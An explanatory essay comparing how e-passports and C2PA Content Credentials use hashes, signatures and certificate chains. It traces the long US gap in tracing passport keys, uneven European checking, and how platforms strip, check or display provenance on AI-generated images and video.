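# What electronic passports teach about signed provenance for AI-generated media

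## How signed passports and signed media work

An electronic passport, or e-passport, is a passport with a computer chip. The chip holds the data printed on the photo page, the holder's photograph and the issuing state's digital signature. A digital signature is a value made with a secret key that lets anyone with the matching public key detect any change to the signed data. The United States began issuing e-passports in 2005 and had issued over 30 million by February 2009, according to *Border Security* (2010), an audit by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO).

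Content Credentials apply the same technique to media. They are signed records of a file's origin and edits, attached to a photograph, video, sound recording or document. An industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), writes the standard, which companies use to label AI-generated images, among other things. In early 2026, C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications and extended the standard to live video.

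A signature helps only if somebody checks it, and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which inspects travellers at ports of entry, did not deploy a system to verify e-passports until June 2022 (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden Applauds CBP for Upgrading Borders Security*). A 2002 US law had required visitors under the Visa Waiver Program, which admits people for short stays without a visa, to carry passports with anti-forgery chips (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, McCaskill Urge Customs and Border Protection to Turn On Anti-Forgery Features*, 2018). For more than sixteen years, the United States put signatures into its own passports and required chips in other countries' passports without being able to fully verify either.

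The weakness GAO found was in inspection at the border, not in the cryptography. GAO judged the State Department's controls over creating signatures to be comprehensive. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that writes the passport standard, concedes that an e-passport has little advantage over a traditional one if border control does not authenticate the chip. Whether signed media will have the same weakness depends in part on what a checker (a border agency, platform, browser, newsroom or viewer) has to do in each system, and on what the checker needs from others to do it.

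### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short value of fixed length that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents Part 12* (2021) permits four hash functions. One of them, SHA-256, reduces a name or a whole film to 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a checker can treat matching hashes as proof of matching data. A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can alter the data, recalculate the hash and replace the old one.

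A digital signature closes that gap. The signer creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The secret key turns a hash into a signature, and the public key lets anyone test whether a given signature fits a given hash. In RSA, one of the three signature methods that ICAO permits for passports, the arithmetic is short. The public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the secret key is a third number, *d*. To sign a hash *h*, the signer calculates

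*s* = *h*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The checker calculates *s*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n* and compares the result with *h*.

As a small example, let *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and let the hash be 4. The signer calculates 4<sup>7</sup> = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 after division by 33, so the signature is 16. The checker calculates 16<sup>3</sup> = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, matching the hash. If someone has altered the data so that its hash is now 5, the checker still gets 4 from the signature, and the two no longer match. To sign the altered data, a forger would need the secret number 7. That is easy to find here, because 33 is 3 × 11 and the secret number can be calculated from the two factors. A real *n* of 2,048 bits has 617 digits, and the method's security depends on how hard it is to factor. Real systems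 also pad the hash in a prescribed way before the calculation.

ICAO's introduction for border authorities describes signing as encrypting with the secret key and checking as decrypting with the public one. That description fits RSA, but it can mislead. The other two permitted methods involve no decryption, and the checker gets only a yes or a no. ICAO also points out that the signature doesn't hide anything, since anyone holding the passport can read the same information on the data page.

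A successful check shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed the data, but not who that holder is, and a computer can make a new pair of keys in a moment. A certificate identifies the holder through a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. Both passports and Content Credentials use the X.509 certificate format, which web browsers also use to identify websites. X.509 has been in use for more than thirty years (C2PA, 2025).

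A certificate is also signed, so the checker needs another public key to verify it, and perhaps another certificate to identify the owner of that key. This chain of trust ends at a trust anchor, a key that the checker already trusts for reasons outside the chain. The top-level certificate cannot prove its own origin, because its owner signs it with the private key that matches the public key it contains. A state that receives such a certificate from another state must therefore confirm it by a separate route, and ICAO gives a phone call or an email as examples.

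### Reading a passport

An e-passport reader first scans the machine-readable lines on the photo page and uses them to unlock the chip. This stops a stranger from reading a closed passport in somebody's pocket. The chip has no battery, so it draws power from the reader's electromagnetic field and works only within about 10 centimetres.

The chip stores its contents in numbered data groups. Data group 1 repeats the machine-readable print, data group 2 holds the photograph, and a state may add others, such as one for fingerprints. When the state issues the passport, its system hashes each data group and signs a list of the hashes. The chip then stores the list, the signature and a document signer certificate, the certificate for the key that made the signature. ICAO calls this package the Document Security Object. The border agency verifies the document signer certificate using the country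 signing certificate, the state's top-level certificate, which it must already have because it does not come from the chip.

Checking all this is called passive authentication, because the chip does no calculation and merely supplies data. ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents Part 11* (2015) prescribes five steps for the border agency's inspection system:

1. Read the Document Security Object from the chip, including the document signer certificate.
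2. Build a chain from a country signing certificate that the agency already trusts to the document signer certificate, and validate it. This includes checking that the state has not revoked the document signer certificate.
3. Use the public key in the document signer certificate to verify the signature on the list of hashes.
4. Read the data groups that the inspection needs.
5. Hash those data groups and compare each result with the corresponding hash in the signed list.

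One signature covers all the data groups. Because the issuing state signs a list of their hashes rather than the groups themselves, an officer can verify the photograph without reading the fingerprints, to which the state may restrict access.

CBP's inspections lacked the second step. GAO reported that in 2010, in the minority of lanes that had e-passport readers, CBP workstations compared the chip's data with the printed page, recalculated the hashes, and used the certificate on the chip, if there was one, to verify the signature. They never checked whether the State Department, or any other passport authority, had issued that certificate. GAO pointed out that a forger could therefore generate a key pair, sign false data with it and supply a home-made certificate, and the signature would verify. Steps one, three, four and five are arithmetic that any workstation can do with what is on the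 chip. Only step two needs something from outside the chip, and without it the other four show only that the chip's contents agree with one another.

ICAO adds some further checks as best practice. One is to compare the country codes in the document signer certificate, the country signing certificate, data group 1 and the printed page. A border system trusts the certificates of many states, so it has to confirm that the chain leads to the state named on the passport, not just to any trusted state. Another check is to confirm that the passport's issue date falls within the period when the state was using that signing key.

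Signing keys are used for a much shorter time than their certificates remain valid. ICAO recommends that a state sign with each document signer key for at most three months and then erase it. The matching certificate must outlast every passport the key signed, so for ten-year passports it is valid for roughly ten years. A country signing key is used for three to five years, and its certificate must cover that period plus the life of every document signer certificate beneath it, for a total of 13 to 15 years. A border system therefore needs about three to five valid country signing certificates for each state at any one time. Short signing periods limit the damage if a key is stolen, because a state can revoke a certificate but not an individual signature. If it revokes a document signer certificate, every passport that relies on it fails the electronic check.

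### Reading a signed image

In Content Credentials, the manifest is the counterpart of the Document Security Object. C2PA describes it as having three parts: assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim, which lists each assertion with its hash and connects the assertions to the signer; and a claim signature, which is a digital signature over the claim. As with a passport, the signer signs a list of hashes, and the signature protects everything on the list.

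The standard defines 20 kinds of assertion and lets organisations add their own. Every manifest must contain two of these, an actions assertion and a hard binding. The actions assertion records what the signer says was done to the file, such as creating, editing or publishing it. The hard binding is usually a hash of the file's bytes, excluding those that hold the manifest. If anyone changes the picture afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the manifest becomes invalid. C2PA specifies five types of hard binding, partly because large video files need different treatment from photographs and partly because some cameras cannot hold a whole file in memory while they hash it.

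Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera writes a manifest whose actions assertion records that it created the image, calculates the hard binding and signs the manifest. The photographer then opens the picture in an editing program, replaces a grey sky using an AI tool and exports the result. Exporting changes the file, so the camera's hash no longer matches it. The program therefore writes a new manifest with a new hard binding and its own signature. It lists the camera's photograph as a "parent ingredient", a direct predecessor of the new file, and records whether the parent's manifest passed validation. The new manifest's actions assertion records that someone opened the file and then edited it.

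C2PA lets the signer attach an AI indicator to each of these actions separately, so a single file can show that a person took a photograph and an AI tool later edited it. If a generator made the whole image, the signer attaches the indicator to the creation action. The signer can also record the prompt, reference images and generator settings as "input ingredients". Somebody has to run the signing software at each of these points, and C2PA recommends doing so only at significant events, such as creating a file or exporting it from an editor, because signing takes effort and each extra manifest makes validation harder.

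Software that checks the edited picture follows much the same steps as a border system. It finds the manifest in the file, reads the signer's certificate and traces it to a certificate authority on a trust list, which names the authorities whose signatures the checker accepts. It verifies the signature over the claim, recalculates the hash of each assertion, and then hashes the image and compares the result with the hard binding. For the camera's photograph, it has the earlier manifest and the editing program's record of validating it. C2PA distinguishes between well-formed, valid and trusted manifests. Anyone can buy or write software that produces a valid manifest, but the manifest is trusted only if the signer's certificate leads back to the trust list, the same test that CBP's workstations omitted.

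Signing certificates expire, and a manifest that relies only on an expired certificate is invalid. To prevent this, the signing software can request a time-stamp, which is a signed statement from an outside service (a time-stamp authority) that the file and its manifest existed at a given moment. A later checker then tests whether the certificate was valid at that moment rather than today. A camera without an internet connection cannot get a time-stamp when it signs, so C2PA allows somebody to add one afterwards, as long as the certificate has not yet expired. *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, is meant to let checkers validate time-stamped signatures indefinitely. That assumes the signature methods stay secure, which is less certain over fifty years than over ten.

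### The two systems compared

Both systems sign hashes and both use X.509 certificates. They differ mainly in who takes part.

| | E-passport | Signed image |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The issuing state | A company or other organisation, through its camera, editing program or AI generator |
| Who vouches for the signer | The state's own country signing authority | A certificate authority on the trust list |
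| Who carries the signature | The traveller, on the passport's chip | Whoever holds or forwards the file, in its manifest |
| Who checks | Border agencies | Any platform, browser, newsroom or viewer with suitable software |
| What the signature covers | Hashes of the personal data, the photograph and any other data groups | Statements about the file's origin and editing, and a hash of its content |
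| How long it must last | Five to ten years, the life of the passport | No fixed limit; a time-stamp keeps it checkable after the certificate expires |

The passport chain is unusually simple because each state has exactly one country signing authority, and only one certificate lies between that authority and the signature on the chip. ICAO contrasts this with the much more complicated arrangements on the internet. A border agency deals with a limited set of issuers, all governments or international organisations. But C2PA's list is open to any certificate authority that meets its policy, and those authorities can certify any number of signers.

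Passport data also stays the same for ten years, whereas people crop, compress and repost pictures all the time. The hard binding cannot distinguish a harmless change from a deceptive one, because both alter the bytes. Under C2PA, the tool that makes the change signs a new manifest, as the editing program did in the example above, but this works only if the tool supports the standard. Airlines and hotels don't rewrite a passport's chip during a journey, so an invalid signature on a passport is a much stronger sign that something is wrong.

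### What a valid signature proves

When a passport passes all five steps, the officer knows that the issuing state signed the data on the chip and that nobody has changed it since. GAO's audit sorts passport fraud into counterfeiting (making a false document), forgery (altering a real one) and the use of a genuine passport by an impostor. Passive authentication is strong evidence against false or altered data on the chip. It doesn't directly detect impostors, but the officer can compare the traveler's face with a photograph that the state vouches for. Passive authentication also cannot tell an original chip from an exact copy, as ICAO acknowledges. To detect copies, states can add chip authentication, which checks that the chip holds a secret key that nobody can read out. ICAO requires the signature but not this check.

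The signature also does not prove that the personal data is correct. Applicants for a US passport must submit evidence of citizenship. If an applicant deceives the passport office with someone else's papers, the State Department will sign the false identity, and the passport will pass every check at the border.

For a signed image, a valid and trusted result means that a signer covered by the trust list made the statements in the manifest and that the file has not changed since. C2PA states that Content Credentials do not show whether the provenance data is true. For example, a camera can validly sign a photograph of a staged scene. The same limit applies to a signed statement that an image was made by AI. A company that signs the output of its own generator is well placed to know whether that statement is correct. The maker of an editing program knows what the program did, but for anything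 earlier it depends on the manifest that arrived with the file, if there was one.

C2PA accepts that such histories have gaps. Somebody may alter a file without updating its record, and a later signer may then attach a new manifest. C2PA holds that a viewer can still trust the file based on trust in that later signer. This is reasonable if the signer is, say, a news agency that investigated the picture before signing it. But if the signer is a program used to export the file, the signature gives no information about what happened during the gap.

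The two kinds of signer also differ in their authority over the facts they sign. US law gives the Secretary of State the power to issue passports, so when the State Department signs a passport, it is certifying its own decision. A camera maker or an AI company can vouch for what its own product did, but it has no authority to decide whether the event in a picture took place. Viewers still have to find that out by other means.

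## When borders began to verify passport chips

Public statements often use "verification" for any of three things border agencies do with passport chips: reading the chip, checking that its data matches the signature stored beside it, and checking that the key behind that signature belongs to the issuing state. CBP was reading some chips in 2006 and checking data against signatures by 2010 at the latest, but it did not begin checking that keys belonged to the issuing states until June 2022. Several European border agencies began checking keys earlier, while others were still not reading chips five years after their governments began issuing them.

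### Reading, matching and tracing

| Act | What the border agency needs | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chip | A reader | A new photograph or name on the printed page, if the forger left the chip alone |
| Matching the data to the signature | A reader and some software, since the chip supplies everything else | A change to the chip's data by someone who did not sign it again |
| Tracing the key to the issuing state | A reliable copy of that state's country signing certificate | Any data that the state never signed |

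Reading the chip is useful even without the other two steps. If a forger pastes a new photograph onto the data page and leaves the chip alone, an officer who reads the chip sees the original holder's face on the screen. The officer also gets a clean digital photograph to compare with the traveller.

Matching adds much less than it appears to because, as GAO warned, a forger can supply the key. In the earlier RSA example, the state's public key was *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, and only the state knew the secret number 7. Suppose a forger writes false data whose hash is 14. Without knowing the state's secret number, the forger can create a new key pair, say *n* = 55 and *e* = 3 with the secret number 27. The forger calculates 14<sup>27</sup>, which leaves a remainder of 9 after division by 55, and stores the signature 9 on the chip with a home-made certificate for the new public key.

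A workstation that takes its key from the chip calculates 9<sup>3</sup> = 729, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 14. This matches the hash, so the signature passes. A workstation that used only the state's real key would divide 729 by 33, get a remainder of 3 and reject the passport. Longer keys would not prevent this forgery, because a 2,048-bit key stops the forger from working out the state's secret, which the forgery doesn't use.

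Security researchers have shown this publicly with a passport chip in the name of Elvis Presley. The chip had a valid signature from a country that does not exist, and a passport reader accepted it. Any system that tried to trace the key would have failed, because no border agency could hold a country signing certificate for an imaginary country. The demonstration proves that one reader didn't trace the key. It doesn't show that a traveller could have entered a country this way, since an officer might well have noticed the name.

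### The United States, 2005 to 2022

The State Department started issuing e-passports in December 2005, according to GAO's first audit, published in July 2007. GAO's second audit also gives 2005, though Senator Ron Wyden's office has given 2007. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CBP, had been testing readers since 2004. RFID Journal's *DHS Completes E-Passport Test at SFO* describes a trial at San Francisco airport in which readers scanned 1,398 e-passports. Robert Mocny, deputy director of the department's visitor-tracking program, US-VISIT, called the test a success and said the biggest problem was that some countries' chips took longer to read than others.

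In 2006 DHS installed 237 e-passport readers at 33 of the 116 airports with inspection posts. It put 212 in primary inspection lanes, where every arriving traveller goes first, and 25 in training areas. The 33 airports handled about 97 percent of travellers from Visa Waiver countries, but GAO found that most of their lanes had no reader. American citizens mostly used the lanes without one, so the US government seldom read the chips in its own passports. Secondary inspection, the separate area where officers examine doubtful documents more closely, also had no readers. DHS had bought 500 readers and kept the rest in storage or used them for training and development.

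The 2007 audit found that the reader software could not validate signatures and that officers knew little about the new passports. The State Department did not give CBP sample e-passports for training until March 2007, fifteen months after the first ones went to the public, and one training officer had used his own passport to teach colleagues. CBP had no schedule for installing readers in the remaining lanes.

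By the second audit, in January 2010, CBP had installed no more readers. Besides comparing the chip with the page and the chip's data with the signature, the existing workstations checked whether the passport or the certificate had expired. The first time CBP read a passport, the workstation stored a hash of the photograph, and at later readings it compared the photograph's hash with the stored one. If any check failed, the workstation showed the officer an error.

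ICAO's procedure does not include comparing the photograph with a stored hash, but this comparison can catch a forgery that matching misses. A forger who replaced the photograph and signed the data again would pass the signature check, but the new photograph would not match CBP's stored hash. The comparison works only if CBP has already seen the passport in its genuine state. If the chip was false on its first trip, CBP stored the hash of a false photograph.

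To trace the document signer certificates as well, CBP needed public keys it did not hold. DHS had tested this function but never put it into operation. The gap affected every e-passport presented at a US border, including those from the 35 Visa Waiver countries.

American passports had some protection even without a signature check. From October 2008 the State Department shared its passport records with DHS, so an officer at a suitably equipped workstation could compare the photograph in the passport with the one on file. That officer didn't need the signature to tell whether the photograph was genuine. GAO described no such arrangement for foreign passports, so the missing signature check mattered most for visitors from abroad, the people for whom Congress had demanded the chips.

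In February 2011 CBP bought 4,400 new chip readers and planned to have 3,838 of them in primary inspection at land, sea and air ports by April, starting with the 40 ports that handled 90 percent of e-passports. GAO marked its 2007 recommendation on readers as implemented. It later closed its two 2010 recommendations, on verifying signatures and obtaining the certificates, as not implemented, after CBP officials said in January 2014 that they would not build the system. For the next eight years CBP still could not tell whose key had signed a chip.

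From 2015 the government required every visitor under the Visa Waiver Program to carry an e-passport. Senators Ron Wyden and Claire McCaskill pointed this out in a letter to CBP's acting commissioner on 22 February 2018, eight years after GAO's second audit. A Wyden aide told FedScoop that the senators had only recently learned of the problem. The senators asked CBP to work with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to determine the true cost of validating signatures, and to have a plan in operation by 1 January 2019.

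The letter quoted in Techdirt's *US Border Officials Have Never Verified Chipped Passports, Despite Demanding Their Usage* says that CBP staff used readers to download data from the chips but lacked the software to authenticate it, so CBP could not tell whether anyone had tampered with the data. In its reply, reported in Biometric Update's *ePassport digital signatures still can’t be verified by CBP*, CBP conceded that it did not verify the country certificate. But it said that it compared the chip's data with the machine-readable lines on the page, flagged any inconsistency to the officer, and verified that chips had not been modified.

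Neither side's wording quite fits what GAO had found. The senators treated CBP as unable to verify signatures, but its 2010 workstations did verify them, using a key of unknown origin. CBP's assurance about modified chips was correct if someone changed the data and left the old signature in place, but not if they signed the data again, unless CBP had changed its workstations since 2010. Its admission about the country certificate suggests that it had not.

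CBP deployed a system to verify e-passports in June 2022, three and a half years after the senators' deadline. By February 2023 it had validated more than 3 million passports from Visa Waiver countries, and it told Wyden's office that the system had contributed to the arrest of 12 people who tried to enter with fraudulent documents. In those cases the system raised an alert in primary inspection, and officers in secondary inspection then found that the documents were fraudulent. CBP could now verify e-passports from every Visa Waiver country except Andorra.

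Twelve arrests in 3 million passports is about one in 250,000. This arrest rate doesn't measure how common forgery was, because a forger who knew of the new check had reason to stay away or use another kind of document. It is also unclear how many of the arrests came from tracing keys. CBP said that "e-Passport technology" had raised the alerts, but these could include mismatches between chip and page that the older workstations would also have flagged. A better test would compare these arrests with those from the years when CBP only read and matched the chip data, but CBP has not published that comparison. The 12 cases do show that people were still presenting fraudulent documents at airports and other ports in 2022.

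### An uneven start in Europe

EU law obliged the 27 member states to issue e-passports from August 2006. The fullest evidence on what their border guards did with the chips comes from *Operational and Technical security of Electronic Passports* (2011), a study commissioned by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The consultancy PwC, a technology company called Collis and the digital security group at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked on it from June 2010 to March 2011.

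The researchers began with the published standards, regulations and research, and found that nearly all the literature on e-passports concerned privacy rather than border security. They then interviewed a dozen people from passport offices, border police, standards bodies and similar organisations, and used the answers to list the points in a passport's life at which fraud could occur. Next they invited more than 100 people to complete an online questionnaire, open from mid-November to the end of December 2010; 59 responded and 35 completed it. In January 2011 experts from the member states met in Warsaw for two days to discuss the results and rate the risks. Finally, the researchers read the chips of 27 passports and five identity cards from 16 states.

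The study concluded that border agencies' use of e-passport functions was "currently limited and not uniform". Seven states said they always or usually read the chip at first-line control, the equivalent of CBP's primary inspection. Five said they did so only occasionally or never. Four states planned to start between 2011 and 2013, and two had no plans to start. Ten said they unlocked chips at first-line control, which is necessary before any data can be read, but only five said they checked the signature through passive authentication, which the study calls the essential security mechanism of the e-passport.

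These numbers are small, and the answers were not always reliable. Three respondents from the Netherlands disagreed on whether their country read chips usually, occasionally or never, and other pairs of respondents also contradicted each other. The researchers used the questionnaire only as an indication and a basis for discussion. The five states that reported passive authentication may not all have completed it for every passport. ICAO's definition of the procedure includes tracing the key, but the study found that border agencies sometimes lacked the country signing certificate needed for this step. The workshop participants nevertheless agreed with the questionnaire results that chip use was at an early stage and confined to a few places in a limited number of countries.

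A state that did want to check chips might have rejected genuine documents. All 32 documents in the sample supported passive authentication, but the researchers sorted them into 21 configurations. In three of these, the signed object on the chip carried a wrong internal identifier. In one more, the chip's copy of the machine-readable lines did not match the printed ones. A strict inspection system might have rejected documents with either fault. The sample came from people at the workshop, so it cannot show how common such faults were among all passports.

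The study's researchers also thought that some press coverage of forged and cloned chips was exaggerated, and that one inspection system's failure to check the chain of signatures was weak evidence about the others. The same applies to the Elvis Presley passport. The questionnaire is a better measure of the problem than that demonstration, because it suggests that about half of the states that opened chips did not check the signatures on them.

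### Whether signatures went unchecked for decades

In the United States, the delay in verifying passport signatures lasted sixteen and a half years, from December 2005 to June 2022, though workstations in some lanes matched signatures during that time without tracing them. For the five European states that reported passive authentication at the end of 2010, the delay was at most about four years from the EU's deadline, though some had issued e-passports before the deadline and may have had a longer delay.

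Automated gates probably account for part of the early European checking. By 2011 several major European airports had gates that let EU citizens through after a machine had read the passport and, at some of them, compared the photograph on the chip with the traveller's face. Frontex had already studied two such systems, Portugal's RAPID and Australia's SmartGate. A gate cannot feel the paper or question the traveller, so it relies on the chip much more than an officer does. If the gate did not check the signature, a forger could put the traveller's own photograph on the chip and the faces would match.

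The evidence that gates checked chip signatures is indirect. At the Warsaw workshop, the experts rated copied chips in automated border control as a high risk, which makes most sense if gates verified signatures. Without that check, a forger could write and sign new data instead of finding a genuine chip whose holder looked similar. On the other hand, the study found no functional specification for inspection systems, and it attributed the existence of weak systems to the lack of a standard procedure joining the physical, electronic and biometric checks. It recommended that Frontex collect performance data from the gates because only a few countries were running them. In 2011, then, a traveller with a false chip might have faced a full check at one airport and none at another in the same passport-free area.

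The number of states that verify chip signatures in 2026 is uncertain, but the number that issue e-passports is much better known. ICAO estimated that over 50 states issued them around the time of GAO's second audit, and by 2018 more than 120 countries and states did, with over a billion e-passports in circulation. ICAO urges border agencies to authenticate the chips but gives no figure for how many do. Membership of its Public Key Directory, the database through which states share passport certificates, would be a poor measure of how many verify signatures, because none of the six member states in the Frontex survey appeared to use other countries' certificates from it at their own borders.

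More recent reporting concerns the next generation of travel documents. In *ICAO commits to progress in digitizing traveler identification systems*, McConvey (2026) reports that ICAO and airports are moving digital identity, biometrics and contactless processing from trials into use, and that interoperability and trust are still the main barriers. This is consistent with patchy verification across borders, but the article does not measure it.

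A proper count would need to record reading, matching and tracing separately, because a government that reads every chip but never traces a key could truthfully say that it checks e-passports, as CBP more or less did in 2018. It would also need to record where the checks take place, since a state may verify fully at its airport gates and hardly at all at a land crossing. Until someone makes such a count, "decades" is fair only for a state that began issuing e-passports in the first wave and still does not trace the keys, because its checks have been incomplete for about twenty years.

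## Who verifies signed media today

An e-passport's signature helps at the border only if the issuing state signs the chip, the chip arrives intact, the border agency checks the signature and the officer sees the result. A signed photograph or video has to pass the same four stages before it helps a viewer:

1. Creation: a camera, editing program or AI generator signs the file.
2. Transit: the manifest stays with the file while people and platforms copy, compress and post it.
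3. Validation: software checks the signature, the certificate and the hash of the content.
4. Display: the viewer sees the result and notices it.

Losses compound across the four stages, so if half the files reaching each stage got through it, only one in sixteen would help anybody. Signed media in late 2026 has trouble at all four stages, whereas the passport system had nearly all its trouble at validation, because states signed their chips and travellers carried them to the border undamaged.

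### Valid and trusted manifests

C2PA gives manifests three cumulative grades. A manifest is Well-Formed if software can parse it and its structure follows the rules, and Valid if the cryptographic checks also succeed. Only the Trusted grade requires a check against the trust list, so on this scale the Elvis Presley chip would be Valid but not Trusted.

Files from some AI companies cannot get past the middle grade. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) examined videos from Seedance 2, a generator sold by BytePlus. Their signing certificates traced back to a root certificate that Mozilla trusts for email but that is not on C2PA's trust list. The researchers had set their checker to tolerate unlisted signers, but one that required signers to be on the list would have treated the videos' signer as unknown.

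Under the standard, software should not show the contents of a manifest that falls short of Valid. If it does, it must warn viewers not to attribute the contents to the signer. The rule sets no condition for manifests that are Valid but not Trusted, so a platform could follow it and still show claims from a signer that nobody has vetted. Even a Trusted result may not rule out a revoked certificate, because a checker may skip asking the certificate authority online, since the query can reveal which file somebody is looking at.

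### The path of one AI-generated video

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) is the clearest test of the whole chain. That October, Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file carried a credential with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They then posted it to eight social platforms, using the default settings for a new post.

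| Stage | What happened to the video | The credential |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | OpenAI signed it | Present |
| Transit | All eight platforms removed the manifest | Lost |
| Validation | Each platform could have checked the file on arrival, but nobody could check the posted copy | Out of the viewer's reach |
| Display | YouTube added a note to the description; the other seven showed nothing | Never shown |

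YouTube's note read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI, and viewers saw it only if they clicked through to the description. The test cannot show whether YouTube based the note on the credential or on another signal. The other seven platforms either did not check the credential or checked it and did not disclose the result.

A platform receives the file before stripping its manifest, so it can still check the manifest. Anyone who gets the file from the platform afterward can't, including a journalist who downloads the clip or a second platform where somebody reposts it. One clip is a weak basis for a percentage, but eight removals out of eight suggest that stripping was routine.

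Other Sora videos lacked credentials before they reached a platform. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which a video saved with Sora's download button kept its credential, but the same video saved through the browser's right-click menu had none. In the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a user reported finding credentials only on videos downloaded without the visible watermark, although OpenAI had said that every Sora video carried credentials. The Washington Post also noted that the version of Sora for software developers attached no credentials.

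People who see such a video on a platform have few places to check it. OpenAI runs a public page that looks for credentials and other marks of its tools, but it supports only images and audio.

### Cameras, phones and generators that sign

Camera makers first added signing to expensive models. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets technical standards for news media, listed later models in a July guide to Content Credentials: high-end Leica and Nikon cameras that use older versions of the standard, two Canon models with a signing system for news organisations, and two Sony cameras and a Sony camcorder. According to *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (2026), a blog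 post by the software company SoftwareSeni, Nikon added signing to its Z6 III in August 2025, then suspended the service over a security flaw and revoked all the certificates. It had not restored the service by early 2026.

Phones matter more for volume. Google supports Content Credentials on its Pixel phones, and Samsung attaches them to images that people edit with AI on the Galaxy S25. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, a review by the community that Adobe founded to promote the standard, credits the Pixel 10 with bringing credentials to millions of people. That figure counts phones and doesn't show how many of their owners' pictures still carry a signature when somebody else sees them.

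In September 2026 Apple announced its own system, Apple Reference Image, an opt-in feature of the iPhone 18 Pro. A new sensor in the main camera signs the image data at the moment of capture, and Apple's servers develop that data into a reference copy that nobody can alter (MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity*, 2026). Viewers can compare this copy with an edited version, and other companies' apps can display it (Apple, 2026). At launch, customers in China cannot use the feature, and those in the EU can view reference images but not take them (Gizmodo's *Apple launches feature to prove iPhone 18 photos are not AI generated*).

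Apple's scheme may not work with anybody else's. The photography blog PhotoWorkout examined a test version of Apple's software in August and concluded that it did not use C2PA's standard (*The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*). If the same is true of the released version, a platform that wants to recognise genuine photographs now has to support two systems.

OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft sign what their generators produce, according to IPTC. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but images and videos from meta.ai did not seem to carry Content Credentials when Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* audited AI labels in March 2026. Meta marks them with unsigned metadata instead.

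Some newsrooms sign their output too. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast as a single video file. In autumn 2026 IPTC reported that Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its journalism and that a Japanese broadcaster had been using the standard in production for a year. In October 2026 the British government's communications service, Government Communications, announced a trial on some of its own content.

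These are announcements, and the one available measurement of signed images on the open web found very few. IPTC's Metawatch project fetches images from websites, many of them news outlets, and checks them for manifests. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22 percent) as of 1 July 2026, up from 0.09 percent in May. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website, and the other 11 came from sites such as The Kathmandu Post and The Astana Times. None carried a camera maker's signature. Of the 11, OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three and Canva two.

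Metawatch sees images only after publishers have processed them, so its figure doesn't separate pictures that nobody signed from pictures whose manifests disappeared before publication. It found 13 of the 15 manifests valid. One image had changed since signing, and one certificate had expired. The project says the 13 signers are on its trust list, but the checking software returned Valid rather than Trusted for all of them.

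### What happens to the manifest on the way

Most stripping is a by-product of ordinary processing. Taking a screenshot creates a new picture with no history, and compressing a video writes a new file. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* tested six kinds of conversion on videos from four companies' generators, using FFmpeg, a free video tool. Every conversion removed the manifest for all four companies, even when it only moved the video into a different kind of file and left the pictures untouched. The result never varied, though the tests covered at most three clips in each combination. Labels written to a Chinese marking standard also disappeared unless FFmpeg was set to copy them.

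IPTC calls the manifest "removable by design" and argues that forcing it to persist might harm compatibility and users' control over their files.

In May 2024, TikTok said it would add Content Credentials to its videos and images and that these would stay on downloaded copies, according to MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024). Seventeen months later, TikTok was among the platforms that removed the credential from the Sora clip.

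As of July 2026, LinkedIn read the manifest, displayed a "cr" pin (the Content Credentials symbol) on the picture, and served a copy of the picture with the manifest removed. Users could see that LinkedIn had found a credential, but they could not confirm it by loading the displayed picture into another checker. In January 2026, a team at Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, had urged platforms to preserve details of where people had edited a file by letting users download the complete manifest or explore it with other tools (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, 2026).

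Publishers lose manifests too, because the systems that store and deliver their pictures often discard metadata or generate smaller versions for phones. IPTC advises publishers to reconfigure these systems and sign every version. It also recommends deleting a photograph's original manifest at publication and attaching a new one that holds only what the publisher will vouch for. The original can reveal when and where the photograph was taken and so endanger a source, and few tools yet support the standard's method of redacting single entries. Replacing the manifest protects people, but the public can then no longer trace the picture to the camera and has to trust the newsroom about the earlier steps.

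### Which platforms and tools check

Companies describe their own checking confidently. TikTok checks uploads for manifests and labels the AI-generated files it finds. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee and had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total includes items identified by Content Credentials, by invisible watermarks and by creators themselves, and C2PA did not report how many AI items TikTok missed.

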